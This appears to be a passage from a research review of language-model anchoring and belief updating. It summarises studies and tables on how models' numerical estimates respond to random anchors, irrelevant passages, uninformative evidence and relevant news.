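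Part of the link between a model's certainty and its resistance to anchors is arithmetic. Suppose a model is choosing between two answers and an anchor adds 0.5 to the log-odds of one of them. If that answer started at 50 per cent, it rises to 62, but if it started at 95, it rises only to 97. The shift in probability is six times as large for the uncertain model, even though the change in log-odds is the same. The smaller shift is still what matters to someone who relies on the answers, but it doesn't show that a confident model gives the anchor any less weight.

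High anchors moved the probabilities more than low ones in all six models, and the difference was statistically significant in four. The contrast was sharpest in the instruction-tuned Qwen model, whose average answer moved towards the high anchor on 86 per cent of questions but towards the low anchor on 50 per cent, the rate expected by chance. Low anchors seem to have changed that model's answers without moving them consistently in either direction.

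The anchor's height may not be the cause. Gandhi died at 78, so the high anchor was off by one year and the low anchor by fourteen. If many questions have anchors this uneven, comparing high anchors with low ones partly compares plausible numbers with implausible ones.

### Known facts and invented quantities

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) compared questions at the two extremes of knowledge, with one set about general-knowledge quantities and the other about commodities Bose had made up. The only model in this experiment was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Each condition produced 150 to 160 usable answers from 20 rounds, which works out to about eight questions.

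The median anchoring index was 0.000 for the known facts and between 0.90 and 1.01 for the invented quantities, compared with Bose's human benchmark of 0.49. The pattern was the same whether the prompt presented the task as routine estimation or told the model it was in a study of anchoring bias. When the model had no assigned personality, telling it about the study raised the median for invented quantities slightly, from 0.95 to 1.01.

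A median of 0.000 does not rule out frequent anchoring, since it would still be zero if 40 per cent of the answers had copied the anchor. Bose accepts that, for the invented commodities, following the only available figure may have been rational.

The experiment doesn't include questions that a model can answer roughly but not exactly, the kind on which people show most of their anchoring. Bose acknowledges this gap but has not yet run such questions. The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, and it tested anchoring on a single model at one temperature setting. Its result for known facts has some outside support. Bose cites a 2026 study by Pagliaro in which eight models showed only weak anchoring on factual quantities.

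### The same number from two sources

Jhang tested newer models than the other studies did and published the analysis plan before the main data collection, in October 2026. Jhang presented each number once as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and once as a figure from a reliable reference source. According to Jhang, the closest earlier design is AnchorBench, a 2026 benchmark by Borjigin and colleagues that also separates plausible from irrelevant anchors.

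The main test has 50 factual questions, 30 of them from SynAnchors, with anchors that are too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. Before estimating, the model has to say whether the answer is higher or lower than the random number, which makes this the stronger of the two anchoring procedures. Each question also has a version without an anchor. The main analysis uses one run per question and condition and relies on the number of questions to average out noise.

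The experiments covered six configurations: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash at low and at high reasoning effort, and two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B. None could search the web. The table gives the average index on the logarithmic scale when the model gave a single estimate, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Model | Answers known in the pilot | Index, random number | Index, reliable source |
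|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 80% | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.09) | 0.43 (0.30 to 0.56) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 70% | 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.10) | 0.49 (0.38 to 0.60) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 85% | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.19) | 0.22 (0.13 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 80% | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.07) | 0.01 (−0.21 to 0.16) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 40% | 0.04 (−0.92 to 0.97) | −0.02 (−0.85 to 0.49) |
| Qwen3-8B | 15% | 0.95 (−0.20 to 2.24) | −0.37 (−1.40 to 0.44) |

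GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 come closest to the behaviour the test is meant to detect. Their estimates hardly moved after a random number, but moved almost halfway towards the same number, on the logarithmic scale, when it came from a source described as reliable. Gemini at low effort showed the same pattern more weakly. At high effort it barely responded to either source, so its steadiness after the random number is weaker evidence of good judgment about sources.

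Few of these comparisons are formal tests. Jhang planned 24 anchoring tests, four for each configuration, but only three went ahead. The pilot ruled out twelve of the 24. It collected 20 estimates without anchors from each configuration, on ten separate questions, and GPT-6.1 Sol and both versions of Gemini already knew 80 to 85 per cent of the answers. Steady estimates from these models would therefore have been weak evidence of resistance to anchors. Sonnet passed this screening with 70 per cent, only two correct answers out of 20 fewer than GPT-6.1 Sol.

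Jhang also decided to use Qwen3-8B only for description, which removed another four tests. Jhang dropped the last five, on Sonnet and gpt-oss-120b, because simulations indicated that 50 questions would be too few to detect an effect reliably.

The remaining three tests examined whether random numbers pulled Sonnet's estimates, whether they pulled those of gpt-oss-120b, and whether asking Sonnet for several estimates changed the pull. None found a significant effect. Jhang warns against reading this as proof that the models' estimates are steady, and the first two results show why. Sonnet's confidence interval runs from −0.07 to 0.10, but that of gpt-oss-120b runs from −0.92 to 0.97. The data for gpt-oss-120b are therefore compatible with anything from almost complete copying of the random number to an almost complete reversal.

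Sonnet's result is much more informative. Jhang had set 0.10 as the smallest index worth caring about, and Sonnet's whole interval lies between −0.10 and 0.10, so it would have passed an equivalence test with that margin. Jhang had not planned such a test, so the result is promising but needs a planned test. Gemini's interval at high effort, by contrast, excludes zero, but every value in it is too small to matter by Jhang's standard.

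### One estimate or five

Jhang also asked every question in a second format, in which the model gives five estimates with weights that add up to 1. The weighted average is used as its answer. Listing several estimates might weaken an anchor's influence, but the results varied by model.

| Model | Index with one estimate | Index with five | Change, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.030 | −0.025 | 0.005 (−0.154 to 0.155) |
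| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.019 | −0.038 | −0.057 (−0.186 to 0.050) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 0.042 | 0.080 | 0.038 (−0.036 to 0.145) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 0.034 | −0.013 | −0.048 (−0.107 to −0.002) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.039 | 0.197 | 0.158 (−0.789 to 1.098) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.946 | 0.338 | −0.608 (−1.990 to 0.765) |

Both intervals include zero by a wide margin, so neither the apparent large improvement for Qwen3-8B (from 0.946 to 0.338) nor the apparent harm to gpt-oss-120b (from 0.039 to 0.197) is established. Jhang doesn't identify a cause for either change.

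The width of the intervals suggests that a few extreme answers may explain the results. With 50 questions, an interval as wide as Qwen3-8B's means that its two estimates for a question, one after each anchor, typically differed by a factor of about 35, although the anchors differ only by a factor of 2.25. If a model's answer is a thousand times larger after the high anchor than after the low one, that question has an index of 8.5 and adds 0.17 to the average by itself. If the larger answer follows the low anchor instead, the average falls by 0.17.

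Asking for five estimates seems to have made wild answers rarer or less extreme. The interval for the index shrank to about half its width for Qwen3-8B, and to a fifth for gpt-oss-120b. Removing wild answers can move the average either way, depending on which anchor they followed, so the format could have lowered one model's index and raised the other's without changing how strongly the anchor influenced either model. This is a conjecture, but it fits the figures better than the idea that asking for five estimates removes anchoring in one model and causes it in the other.

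For gpt-oss-120b, the less erratic answers obtained with five estimates also provide some evidence, which the single estimates could not, of a modest pull from a number that the prompt described as random. The index is 0.197, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.42 that excludes zero, though this is one of many unadjusted comparisons.

In a later pilot with only four problems per condition, Jhang also changed the response scale. GPT-4o-mini had to estimate a probability in a mixed group, and it gave five estimates each time. High and low irrelevant anchors produced answers 3.3 percentage points apart on a scale from 0 to 100, but only 0.9 points apart on a scale from 0 to 13. In a larger preregistered experiment with four other models and no irrelevant anchors, answering from 0 to 13 made estimates much less accurate, increasing the average error by 7 to 8 points.

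### Knowledge of the answers or resistance to the number

A model can look much more resistant to irrelevant numbers simply because it knows more answers. Suppose a model's index is 0 on questions it can answer and 0.5 on the rest. If it knows 20 per cent of the answers, its average index is 0.40. A successor that knows 80 per cent and is just as susceptible on the rest would average 0.10, which is three quarters lower.

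Something like this has probably happened to SynAnchors. Huang and colleagues chose questions whose answers the models of the time did not know. Six of the ten questions in Jhang's pilot came from that set, and GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash knew 70 to 85 per cent of the answers. These models would show a large improvement on the 2025 questions even if only their knowledge had changed. Bose's results for gpt-oss-120b, which range from no anchoring on familiar facts to almost complete copying on invented ones, also fit this account.

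Owusu and Feldman's results suggest that having a settled answer protects a model from the influence of irrelevant numbers, whether or not that answer is correct. Some of the apparent progress could therefore come from models becoming more certain, including about wrong answers.

Knowledge can't fully explain Sonnet's steadiness after random numbers, though, because Jhang's models saw the same questions with the same numbers from both sources. If Sonnet had been steady only because it knew the answers, it should have been just as steady after the reliable source. Instead, its average index rose from 0.02 with random numbers to 0.49 with the reliable source. If it also knew 70 per cent of the answers in the main test and never moved on those, it would need an index of 1.6 on the remaining 30 per cent to average 0.49, which would mean overshooting the anchor by a wide margin. More plausibly,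 when a reliable source contradicted answers that Sonnet could have produced unaided, it gave up some of them, but it kept them when the contradiction came from a random-number generator.

The same reasoning gives a rough figure for Sonnet's resistance on the 30 per cent of questions it couldn't answer. If all its movement after random numbers occurred on those questions, its index on them was about 0.06 and could have been as high as 0.32. Even the upper figure is below the usual human range, although that range uses the ordinary index and Jhang's figures use the logarithmic one. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the same calculation gives an upper figure of about 0.44, so it may still anchor as much as people usually do on the few questions it couldn't answer. Both models' figures depend on the share of questions each could answer, which was estimated from only ten questions.

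Another of Jhang's experiments uses questions with no factual answer that a model could have memorised. It describes 32 everyday decisions between two options and asks for the probability that one of them is better for the person concerned. In one condition, the prompt says that a random process has preselected one of the options and that switching is free, so the irrelevant information is a label instead of a number. Moving the preselection from one option to the other changed the average probability by 1.4 points for Sonnet and did not change it for GPT-6.1 Sol or either version of Gemini. When an independent adviser recommended an option instead, GPT-6.1 Sol's probability moved by 50 points and Sonnet's by 53, so neither model was answering 50 per cent regardless of the prompt.

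Together with the two-source comparison, this makes it likely that GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 discount information they know to be random, and that better knowledge explains only part of their low scores. However, the evidence comes from one single-author preprint that ran each question once per condition. Vaccaro's 2,430 versions of one anchoring test show how much an index can depend on the exact prompt.

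It also applies only to numbers that the prompt calls random. An order number in a pricing request, or a percentage from an unrelated news story, usually has no such label. Huang and colleagues came closest to testing such numbers when they found that merely mentioning a slot machine affected 13 per cent of questions for GPT-4o and 15 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Those models are now well behind the leading ones, and a slot machine is easier to recognise as irrelevant than an order number.

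## Experiments with irrelevant sentences and uninformative evidence

A remark about rain in Lisbon gives a model no number to copy, but it could still change an estimate by distracting the model, making it less sure of its answer, or leading it to look for a connection that doesn't exist. Researchers have tested passages about other subjects, repeated facts, statements that there is nothing new to report, and inconclusive experimental results. These experiments don't include remarks about the weather or similar small talk, so they provide only indirect evidence of how such remarks affect estimates.

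Their results also differ. Some models became less confident and less accurate after an unrelated passage, while another kept nearly all its estimates unchanged after a list of facts it had already seen.

### Passages about something else

Kim and colleagues stated the irrelevance condition formally and also tested whether models meet it. They used questions on school science, trivia and arithmetic from three public datasets, each with a passage that supports the correct answer. To make irrelevant evidence, they shuffled the passages within each dataset, so that a question about how animal cells get energy might come with a passage about flat tyres. The model gave its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct.

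| Model | Questions | Confidence, no passage | Confidence, irrelevant passage | Accuracy, no passage | Accuracy, irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Science | 85.1% | 71.4% | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Trivia | 82.7% | 69.0% | 84.6% | 69.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | Arithmetic | 74.0% | 76.5% | 7.8% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o | Science | 92.5% | 86.1% | 73.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | Trivia | 91.5% | 87.8% | 94.0% | 93.5% |
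| GPT-4o | Arithmetic | 92.4% | 89.0% | 24.0% | 19.5% |

Accuracy fell in all six rows, and confidence fell in five. The models did use relevant passages, since giving GPT-4o the correct passage raised its accuracy on science questions from 73 to 91.5 per cent.

Kim and colleagues call the fall in accuracy significant, but their p-values range from 0.052 to 0.07, just above their own threshold of 0.05. The test was weak because it used only the six averages and ignored the number of questions behind each. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 14 points on 1,095 science questions, which is more than six standard errors and far too large to be chance. GPT-4o answered only 200 questions from each dataset, and its fall from 73 to 70 per cent could easily be chance.

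The confidence figures are harder to interpret because the model's guess can change along with its confidence, whereas the estimate in the bill test always refers to the same event. In one of Kim and colleagues' illustrations, a model that reads about flat tyres answers "tire" to the question about cells, with a confidence of 10 per cent. If one answer in ten changed like this, an average confidence of 85 per cent would fall to 77.5 per cent, even if the model's confidence in the other nine stayed the same.

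The wording of the prompt could also lower the figures. It asks for the probability that the guess is correct "based on the given evidence", and a passage about tyres doesn't support any answer about cells, so a low number might be a literal reply to the question. Results for a third model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, suggest that the wording matters. Its stated confidence on trivia questions fell from 91 to 45 per cent after an irrelevant passage. Kim and colleagues also used a prompt that didn't ask for a percentage, and measured confidence by the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer. By that measure, its confidence stayed at 88 per cent.

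Gemini's accuracy fell by about 24 points with both prompts, so the passages did harm its answers. The probability of GPT-3.5's words also fell, from 83 to 70 per cent on trivia, so the request for a percentage can't explain every fall in confidence.

Kim and colleagues then made the passages more obviously irrelevant by pairing science and trivia questions with arithmetic solutions, and arithmetic questions with trivia passages. Confidence and accuracy moved closer to what they had been without a passage, but did not fully return. This suggests that a passage distracts a model more when it could plausibly belong with the question. But passages from different datasets also differ in length and style, so the difference in subject may not be the only cause.

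Another condition used passages that mention the correct answer for no good reason, for instance because a conversation happened to remind someone of mitochondria. GPT-3.5's accuracy on science questions rose from 67 to 85 per cent, while its stated confidence fell slightly, from 85 to 84. The model apparently adopted answers from these passages without reporting more confidence in them. Treating the mention as a hint may have been reasonable, as it may be with a number that a questioner chooses. Testing how readily models copy a baseless answer would also require passages that mention wrong answers.

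### Repeated facts and reports of nothing new

Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, found far steadier estimates. Using the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients, they asked Qwen3-8B for the probability that a patient would need invasive ventilation (a machine breathing for the patient through a tube) within 24 hours. The prompt contained the patient's earlier measurements and the model's previous estimate. They then varied only the new information, using eight versions for each of 4,545 transitions from one assessment to the next.

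In the neutral version, the prompt stated that no new respiratory measurements were available, and the model's estimates did not change. In the redundant version, the prompt repeated the earlier measurements, which is similar to restating facts in the bill test. The average absolute change was 0.74 percentage points, and 96.99 per cent of the estimates did not change.

The other six versions were positive controls, in which the patient's breathing got better or worse by a set amount.

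| Strength of evidence | Breaths per minute | Oxygen saturation | Oxygen supply | Estimate after worsening | Estimate after improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 4 | 2 points | 1 litre/min | +16.4 points | −11.7 points |
| Moderate | 8 | 4 points | 2 litres/min | +30.9 points | −18.7 points |
| Strong | 14 | 7 points | 4 litres/min | +45.2 points | −25.6 points |

Worsening evidence of every strength raised the estimate in at least 97 per cent of transitions, and improving evidence lowered it in 87 to 92 per cent. The model therefore responded to new information, but it reacted more strongly to worsening evidence than to improving evidence. For moderate and strong evidence, this remained true after Zeng and Zhang allowed for how much room each estimate had to rise or fall.

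Repeating known facts changed the estimates by an average of 0.74 points, but only about 137 of the 4,545 estimates changed at all. Those must have moved by about 25 points on average, which is as large as the average response to strong evidence of a patient's improvement.

Zeng and Zhang turned off random sampling, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain these jumps. But without a measure of how much harmless rewordings shift the estimates, it's unclear whether the repetition itself caused the jumps.

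The model may also have stayed steady because it could repeat its previous estimate when there was nothing new. In a separate experiment, Zeng and Zhang replaced the previous estimate with an invented one and kept the current evidence the same. Raising the invented figure from 10 to 90 per cent raised the new estimate by 26.2 points. That is equivalent to an anchoring index of 0.33, close to the 0.36 for people who watched the wheel of fortune. However, the model had some reason to trust a figure presented as its own earlier assessment, so the anchor wasn't entirely irrelevant.

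However, estimates can stay steady without an earlier answer in the conversation. In Gibson and colleagues' medical allocation experiment, repeating the case or stating that there was no further clinical information caused no detectable shift, even in fresh conversations.

Qwen3-8B's forecasts were still poor. When it assessed each patient without seeing its previous estimate, its Brier score was 0.281, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50 per cent. It gave a patient who went on to need ventilation a higher risk than one who didn't only about 54.5 per cent of the time, little better than chance.

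### Inconclusive results

An inconclusive experiment is less clearly irrelevant, because it concerns the right subject but provides little evidence either way. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models biological hypotheses, for example that a drug raises the activity of a gene in one type of cancer cell. They revealed up to 16 related results one at a time and recorded the probability the model gave the hypothesis after each.

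They measured each shift in *decibans*, a unit for the weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = 10 × log₁₀(odds after the result / odds before it)

Decibans are base-10 log-odds multiplied by 10, so 10 decibans multiply the odds by 10 and 3 decibans roughly double them. A shift from 60 to 64 per cent is about 0.7 decibans. A committee approval with a likelihood ratio of 3 should shift an estimate by about 4.8 decibans, and irrelevant information should shift it by 0.

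Igoe and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B, and versions of Qwen3 they had trained to give accurate probabilities. On average, supporting results raised every model's estimate, refuting results lowered it, and inconclusive results had only a small effect.

This is encouraging, but individual estimates may still have moved, because opposite shifts can cancel in these signed averages. A small average is also less impressive if the model responds weakly to everything. After all 16 results, Opus 5's estimates had moved an average of only 1.39 decibans towards the correct answer, enough to raise a forecast from 50 to 58 per cent. Those of untrained Qwen3, answering without written reasoning, had moved 4.37 decibans, enough to raise it from 50 to 73 per cent.

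An inconclusive result can also justify a small shift in an estimate. If a drug has no clear effect on a gene in one type of cell, it is a little less likely to affect that gene in another type, so the ideal shift is slightly negative.

The sets of evidence also included results about unrelated genes, drugs or traits, which are closer to irrelevant information. Biologists ranked the kinds of evidence by relevance, and Igoe and colleagues compared this ranking with how far the estimates shifted. A correlation of 1 would mean that more relevant results always produced larger shifts. For untrained Qwen3 without reasoning, the correlation was 0.07 in the drug experiments. The best trained version scored between 0.18 and 0.37, depending on the field. Even an ideal forecaster would score below 1, because a highly relevant experiment can still be inconclusive, but 0.07 suggests that relevance had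 little effect on how far the untrained model's estimates shifted.

All the models also appeared to overreact. Igoe and colleagues compared the size of the shifts with how often the hypotheses turned out to be true. Untrained Qwen3's shifts were about eight times too large when it answered without reasoning, the best trained version's were close to the right size, and the two commercial models' fell in between. However, Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that most of the models gave only one sampled answer at each step, so random variation between answers makes the overreaction look worse than it is.

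### Retracted truth judgements and wrong answers

In *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) asked models for labels instead of numbers. In their method, P-StaT, a model labels a true statement, such as "The city of Surat is located in India", as true, false or neither. It then labels the same statement again after being given 100 statements that are neither true nor false of the real world. Some come from well-known fiction, such as the statement that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. Others concern invented things, such as the city of Norminsk in Jamoates.

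Dies and colleagues count a retraction when a model first judges a true statement to be true but no longer does so after the additional text. They tested 16 open models on statements about cities, medicines and word definitions. Statements about invented things led models to retract up to 36.3 per cent of their earlier judgements, while familiar fiction led to fewer retractions.

A truth judgement is the most probable of the three labels, so a small change in the probabilities can change it. For example, if a model gives "true" a probability of 45 per cent and "neither" 43 per cent, a shift of 2 percentage points from "true" to "neither" is enough for a retraction. Like graded belief stability, a retraction rate therefore doesn't measure how far the probabilities moved. It also includes only changes away from "true". Dies and colleagues record changes in the other direction separately.

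The 100 statements may not be irrelevant. They describe places that don't exist, so a model might treat the next question as being about an invented world too, where "neither" could be a reasonable answer. A version with 100 ordinary, unrelated facts would help separate the effect of the invented content from the effect of a long prompt, but the experiment doesn't include one.

Dies and colleagues also report retractions of up to 32.7 per cent from a classifier that reads the models' internal activity. They retrained the classifier to treat the invented statements as true, then checked which real facts it no longer labelled true. The figure helps to show how similarly a model represents inventions and facts, but it doesn't measure a response to a probe, because the models read no additional text in this version.

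Accuracy benchmarks have a related limitation in that they don't measure the direction or size of a shift in a model's answer. GSM-DC adds irrelevant statements to school-level arithmetic problems, and NoisyBench adds irrelevant material to a wider range of tasks. If a model gets fewer answers right, the additions have distracted it. But when the correct answer is 42, changes to 41, 43 and 4,200 each count as one error.

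A model that is bad at ignoring distractors in arithmetic may also be bad at ignoring them in forecasts, so these benchmarks are a useful warning, but they can't replace a test with numerical estimates.

### Clues that send people back to 50 per cent

People also change their estimates after uninformative sentences, often in a way that the average shift would not show. In a laboratory experiment in *Fooling Yourself* (Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues, 2026), participants read about a series of thefts, each with two suspects. After each clue in a sequence, they estimated the probability that a particular suspect was guilty, and they were paid for accuracy. Some clues named a suspect. Others described the investigation without mentioning either suspect, and participants knew that these were equally likely whoever was guilty, so the correct response was to leave the estimate unchanged.

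A second group worked on the same problem, but with coloured balls drawn from one of two urns, where a white ball was equally likely to be drawn from either urn. A third group read the theft story with a message that there was no new information in place of each uninformative clue.

| Version | Estimates that changed | Average absolute shift | Participants who tended to reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story with uninformative clues | 76.3% | 14.2 points | 36.7% |
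| Urns with white balls | 63.6% | 10.3 points | 21.6% |
| Story with "no new information" messages | 61.7% | 5.1 points | 8.9% |

Many of the shifts after uninformative clues were resets to exactly 50 per cent, sometimes from estimates that strongly favoured one suspect. Someone who goes from 90 to 50 per cent responds as though the clue were nine times as likely if the other suspect were guilty. That would be about 9.5 decibans of evidence, but the clue provides none.

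The third group provides a noise floor, since people in it changed their estimates by 5.1 points on average even when told there was nothing new. They may still have been thinking about the earlier clues. Resets almost disappeared in this group, though, so the story alone did not cause them.

Earlier evidence on people is mixed. Albertazzi and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which neutral evidence moved people's judgements towards 50 per cent, and a 2004 study in which people largely ignored it when they revised their estimates step by step.

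Resets to 50 per cent would be easy to miss in a language model, because resets from above and below cancel out in the average signed shift. A tester can detect them by counting the answers of exactly 50. Igoe and colleagues have released their models' individual predictions, so a tester could count how many of those made after inconclusive results were exactly 50.

### Why the results disagree

The clearest pattern is that text does less harm when it is more obviously irrelevant. Kim and colleagues found less distraction with passages from a different field, and Albertazzi and colleagues found almost no resets when a message stated that there was no new information. Both studies compared different texts within a single experiment, so differences between models or participants don't explain the pattern. The clinical results also fit, since the neutral version plainly stated that there were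 no new measurements.

The prompt format probably contributes. Kim and colleagues called the irrelevant passage "evidence" and told the model to base its answer on it, which makes the passage harder to ignore. A model can more easily keep its previous estimate when the prompt includes it, as Zeng and Zhang's did.

Newer models may also be better at ignoring irrelevant text, but the evidence is weaker. GPT-4o lost less accuracy than GPT-3.5 on science and trivia, but Gemini 1.5 Flash lost more than either on trivia. Qwen3-8B is a small model, so its steadiness is unlikely to come from greater ability. Nobody has run the clinical test on GPT-3.5 or the shuffled passages on Qwen3-8B, so the effect of the model can't be separated from the effect of the test.

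The subject of the questions could also affect the results. Zeng and Zhang always asked for the same kind of risk, based on the same few measurements, which makes it easy to see that nothing relevant has changed. Trivia questions can be about anything, and an unrelated passage may suggest a wrong answer.

If the main factor is how obvious the irrelevance is, the remark about rain in Lisbon should be fairly harmless, because it is plainly unrelated to a Canadian bill. A sentence reporting that another country's parliament has just approved a fisheries bill would be a harder test, because it looks relevant but gives almost no evidence about whether the Canadian bill will pass. The news articles that people paste into prompts contain many such sentences.

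## Forecasting tasks: staying steady while still responding to evidence

A model that holds its estimate steady under irrelevant information is useful only if it also changes the estimate in response to relevant evidence. Suppose four models each give the Canadian bill a 60 per cent chance of passing. Each answers again after a slot machine stops on 85, which is irrelevant, and again after news that the committee has approved the bill, which should raise the estimate to 82 per cent.

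| | Hardly moves after relevant information | Moves correctly after relevant information |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly moves after irrelevant information | Stubborn: 60% after the slot machine, 61% after the approval | Discriminating: 61% after the slot machine, 80% after the approval |
| Moves after irrelevant information | Misdirected: 70% after the slot machine, 61% after the approval | Suggestible: 70% after the slot machine, 82% after the approval |

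A test without positive controls would rank the stubborn model first, even though that model is much less accurate than the discriminating one. Suppose the committee approves 90 per cent of the bills that later pass and 30 per cent of those that later fail. If 60 per cent of bills pass, the committee approves 66 per cent of all bills, and the correct estimate of a bill's chance of passing is about 82 per cent if the committee approves it and about 18 per cent if it does not.

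A model that makes these updates has an expected Brier score of about 0.148, while one that stays at 60 per cent scores 0.24. If irrelevant remarks also shifted the first model's estimates up or down by 10 percentage points at random, its score would worsen only to 0.158. When the evidence is this strong, ignoring it worsens the score far more than being moderately swayed by irrelevant remarks.

### Sentences with a known direction

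In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) measured the response to relevant information on its own. The test used up to 240 items, each with an everyday scene, a statement about it, one sentence that made the statement more likely, and another that made it less likely. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. The model estimated the statement's probability without an extra sentence and then, in a separate conversation, with one.

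All 15 model configurations moved their estimates in the right direction on average, by 16.1 to 28.9 percentage points. GPT-6.1 Sol's average movement was 25.3 points, and 83 per cent of its individual shifts were in the right direction. The much smaller OLMo-2-7B averaged 20.0 points, but only 55 per cent of its shifts were in the right direction, and it left 29 per cent of its estimates unchanged. Some apparent mistakes may come from the labels, since people judging these sentences in the original dataset agreed with the labels only 83.6 per cent of the time.

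Random numbers hardly changed the estimates of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Jhang's anchoring tests. Both models' estimates moved by more than 20 points here, so the models seem to belong in the discriminating cell of the table, although the two experiments used different questions.

Jhang also compared two ways of introducing the same sentence, "Here is something else you learned" and "Someone said that". Hearsay produced detectably smaller shifts in 13 of the 15 configurations, by 2.0 to 8.9 points. A smaller shift is sensible, because hearsay may be false. But the reduction was uneven for GPT-6.1 Sol, whose average response fell from 24.7 to 16.5 points for weakening sentences and only from 25.9 to 23.3 for strengthening ones. For OLMo-2-7B, hearsay greatly reduced the response to strengthening sentences but did not reduce the response to weakening ones. Jhang treats these differences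 as exploratory.

Hearsay also made GPT-6.1 Sol move in the wrong direction slightly more often, in 11.7 per cent of cases instead of 9.2. Jhang interprets these reversals as a change in the direction of the model's response, not just its size. However, most conditions ran only once per item, and random variation reverses more shifts when the true shifts are smaller.

The answer format had a larger effect on the small models. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one produced fewer answers near 0 or 100 per cent, but it cut OLMo-2-7B's average shift from 20.0 to 6.3 points and Qwen3-8B's from 18.6 to 10.7. GPT-6.1 Sol's average shift fell by only 2.5 points. A format that weakens a model's response to everything will also lower the anchoring index, so a tester who uses a format to reduce anchoring needs to check that the model still responds to evidence.

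The labels give only a direction, so these results do not show whether the shifts were the right size. Jhang does not claim that the models moved too much or too little.

### How far an estimate should move

To judge the size of a shift, we need a likelihood ratio to compare it with. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) get this ratio from the model itself. In one example, a speaker's favourite author is either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers reading social observers.

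They measure how probable the model makes each author before and after it reads the evidence, and how probable it makes the evidence after each author's name. With c₁ and c₂ for the two authors and x for the evidence, the two updates are:

expected update = log[P(x|c₁) / P(x|c₂)]

observed update = log[P(c₁|x) / P(c₂|x)] − log[P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

Under Bayes' rule the two would be equal. The *Bayesian coherence coefficient* is the correlation between them. Imran and colleagues calculated it over 6,460 combinations of evidence, context and pairs of options. It ranged from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen2.5 model with almost 15 billion parameters, and generally rose with model size.

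The correlation can be high even when a model's updates are too small. A model that always made a tenth of the expected update would have a correlation of 1. Imran and colleagues therefore also report the slope of observed against expected updates, which would be 1 for a perfect Bayesian. It was below 1 in every model, and only 0.48 in the large Qwen2.5 model. With that slope, a committee approval with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise a forecast from 60 to about 72 per cent instead of 82.

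The low slopes may partly reflect the method, because errors in the measured likelihoods flatten the slope even if the model updates correctly. Imran and colleagues found lower slopes when the evidence was less probable text, and suspect that this helps explain the result. They also tested only models without instruction training, and read probabilities from tokens instead of asking for estimates. Igoe and colleagues found that models judging biological hypotheses overreacted to evidence, so we can't assume that language models always update too little.

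### Real news

In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026) introduced EvolveCast, a test that pairs forecasting questions with real news. It contains 1,613 pairs from 203 questions on Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. For each comment on a question, they searched for news from the preceding week and kept the article closest in meaning to the comment. They had the model forecast the event with and without the article's title and headline, then compared the difference between its two forecasts with the change in the Metaculus community's forecast.

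Yuan and colleagues tested six small open models, with about 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and classified each change in forecast as up, down or still. The best model agreed with the community 35 per cent of the time and the worst 22 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for random choice. When the models were asked directly which way the news should move the forecast, the best agreement rose to 49 per cent. The models could therefore extract some of the direction from the news, but didn't express it well as a change between two numbers.

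Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models' updates were often inconsistent or too small. The evidence that they were inconsistent is stronger than the evidence that they were too small. As Jhang points out, the paper's main results include squared errors and agreement on direction, but don't directly compare the sizes of the shifts. A large squared error could come from moving too little, too much or the wrong way.

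The different scales also make the sizes of the shifts hard to compare. The models answered in steps from 1 to 10, so they couldn't express a shift of 3 percentage points. A formula compressed the community's probabilities, turning a rise from 50 to 100 per cent into a rise from 50 to 73, while the models' answers could use the whole range.

When the two larger reasoning models received all the articles up to that date instead of only the latest, their agreement with the community fell, from 35 to 32 per cent for one and from 34 to 30 per cent for the other. They also changed their estimates more often when the community had not changed its own. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models were accumulating noise, which would put them nearer the suggestible cell of the table than the stubborn one.

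### When the earlier estimate is better

New information can make a model's estimates less accurate. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) gave seven models some of a patient's measurements and obtained a probability of diabetes. They then revealed the remaining measurements in the same conversation and obtained a second probability. The first probability had a better Brier score than the second for every model except GPT-4o.

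The models classified existing medical records rather than forecasting events. Pal and colleagues also made the models answer with a single letter and took the probability from that token. This probability may be far more extreme than a model's considered estimate.

The models may have learned something from the extra measurements even if their Brier scores got worse. For example, a model might first give its diagnoses a 70 per cent probability and be right 65 per cent of the time, then give them 99 per cent and be right 70 per cent of the time. Its Brier score would worsen from 0.23 to 0.29, despite the more accurate diagnoses, because it had become too confident.

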